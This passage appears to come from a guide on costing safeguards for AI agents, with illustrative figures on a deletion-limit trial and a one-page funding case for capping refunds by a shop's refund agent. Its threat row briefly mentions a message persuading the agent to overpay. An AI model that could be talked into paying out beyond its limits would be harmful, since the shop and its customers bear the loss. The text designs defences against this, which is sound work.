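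The 500 tests would probably also give the same results with and without the deletion limit, because none would involve a mass deletion. At 250 deletion tasks a month, collecting 15 million clean cases would take 5,000 years. Recording mode would leave the real database unprotected, so the shop should run this trial only on a copy of it.

A smaller loss could justify retiring the limit. If a 30-day holding area and a separate backup reduced the cost of a mass deletion to $200 of staff time, the break-even rate would be one in 500, and 1,500 clean cases would be enough. The shop would first have to practise restoring the data, because the $200 figure holds only if the restoration works.

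### A one-page case for funding a check

A manager choosing between a check and a new feature needs the main facts on one page. This example asks for a rule on the refund agent's payment tool, again with illustrative figures:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is the check? | Refunds on an order may never add up to more than the customer paid. |
| What is the threat? | The agent misreads an order, or a message persuades it to overpay. |
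| What is the evidence? | Finance found nine bad refunds last quarter. Eight exceeded the price paid, by $340 on average. |
| Why aren't existing checks enough? | All nine were below the $500 limit. |
| What will it miss? | False claims for the correct price, like the ninth refund. |
| What does it cost? | $4,800 to build, then $380 a month: $300 for upkeep and $80 for false alarms. |
| What does it save? | $10,880 a year, for a net benefit of $1,520 in the first year and $6,320 in later years. |
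| When does it break even? | At 28 overpayments in the first year and 14 a year after that. |
| What is the worst loss it prevents? | A fraudster claims $500 a hundred times on one $60 order, taking about $50,000. |
| How does it affect customers? | About 20 a month wait for staff to approve a legitimate payment above the price, such as compensation for a late delivery. |
| Who owns it? | The payments lead, by name, with a named deputy. Finance counts the errors. |
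| How will the shop know it works? | Each night, a test requests two $40 refunds on a $60 order. The first must succeed and the second must fail. |
| What are the exceptions? | The support manager may approve up to $50 above the price. This expires on 31 March 2027. |
| When will the shop review it? | On 1 June 2027. |
| What is the request? | Ten days of one engineer's time in January. |

Eight overpayments are a small sample, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 14 and 63 a year. At the low end, the rule would barely cover its running costs and might never repay the cost of the ten days spent building it. The decision would then depend on the $50,000 fraud. If the manager expects such a fraud even once in ten years, preventing it is worth another $5,000 a year, which is enough to repay the cost of building the rule within the first year.
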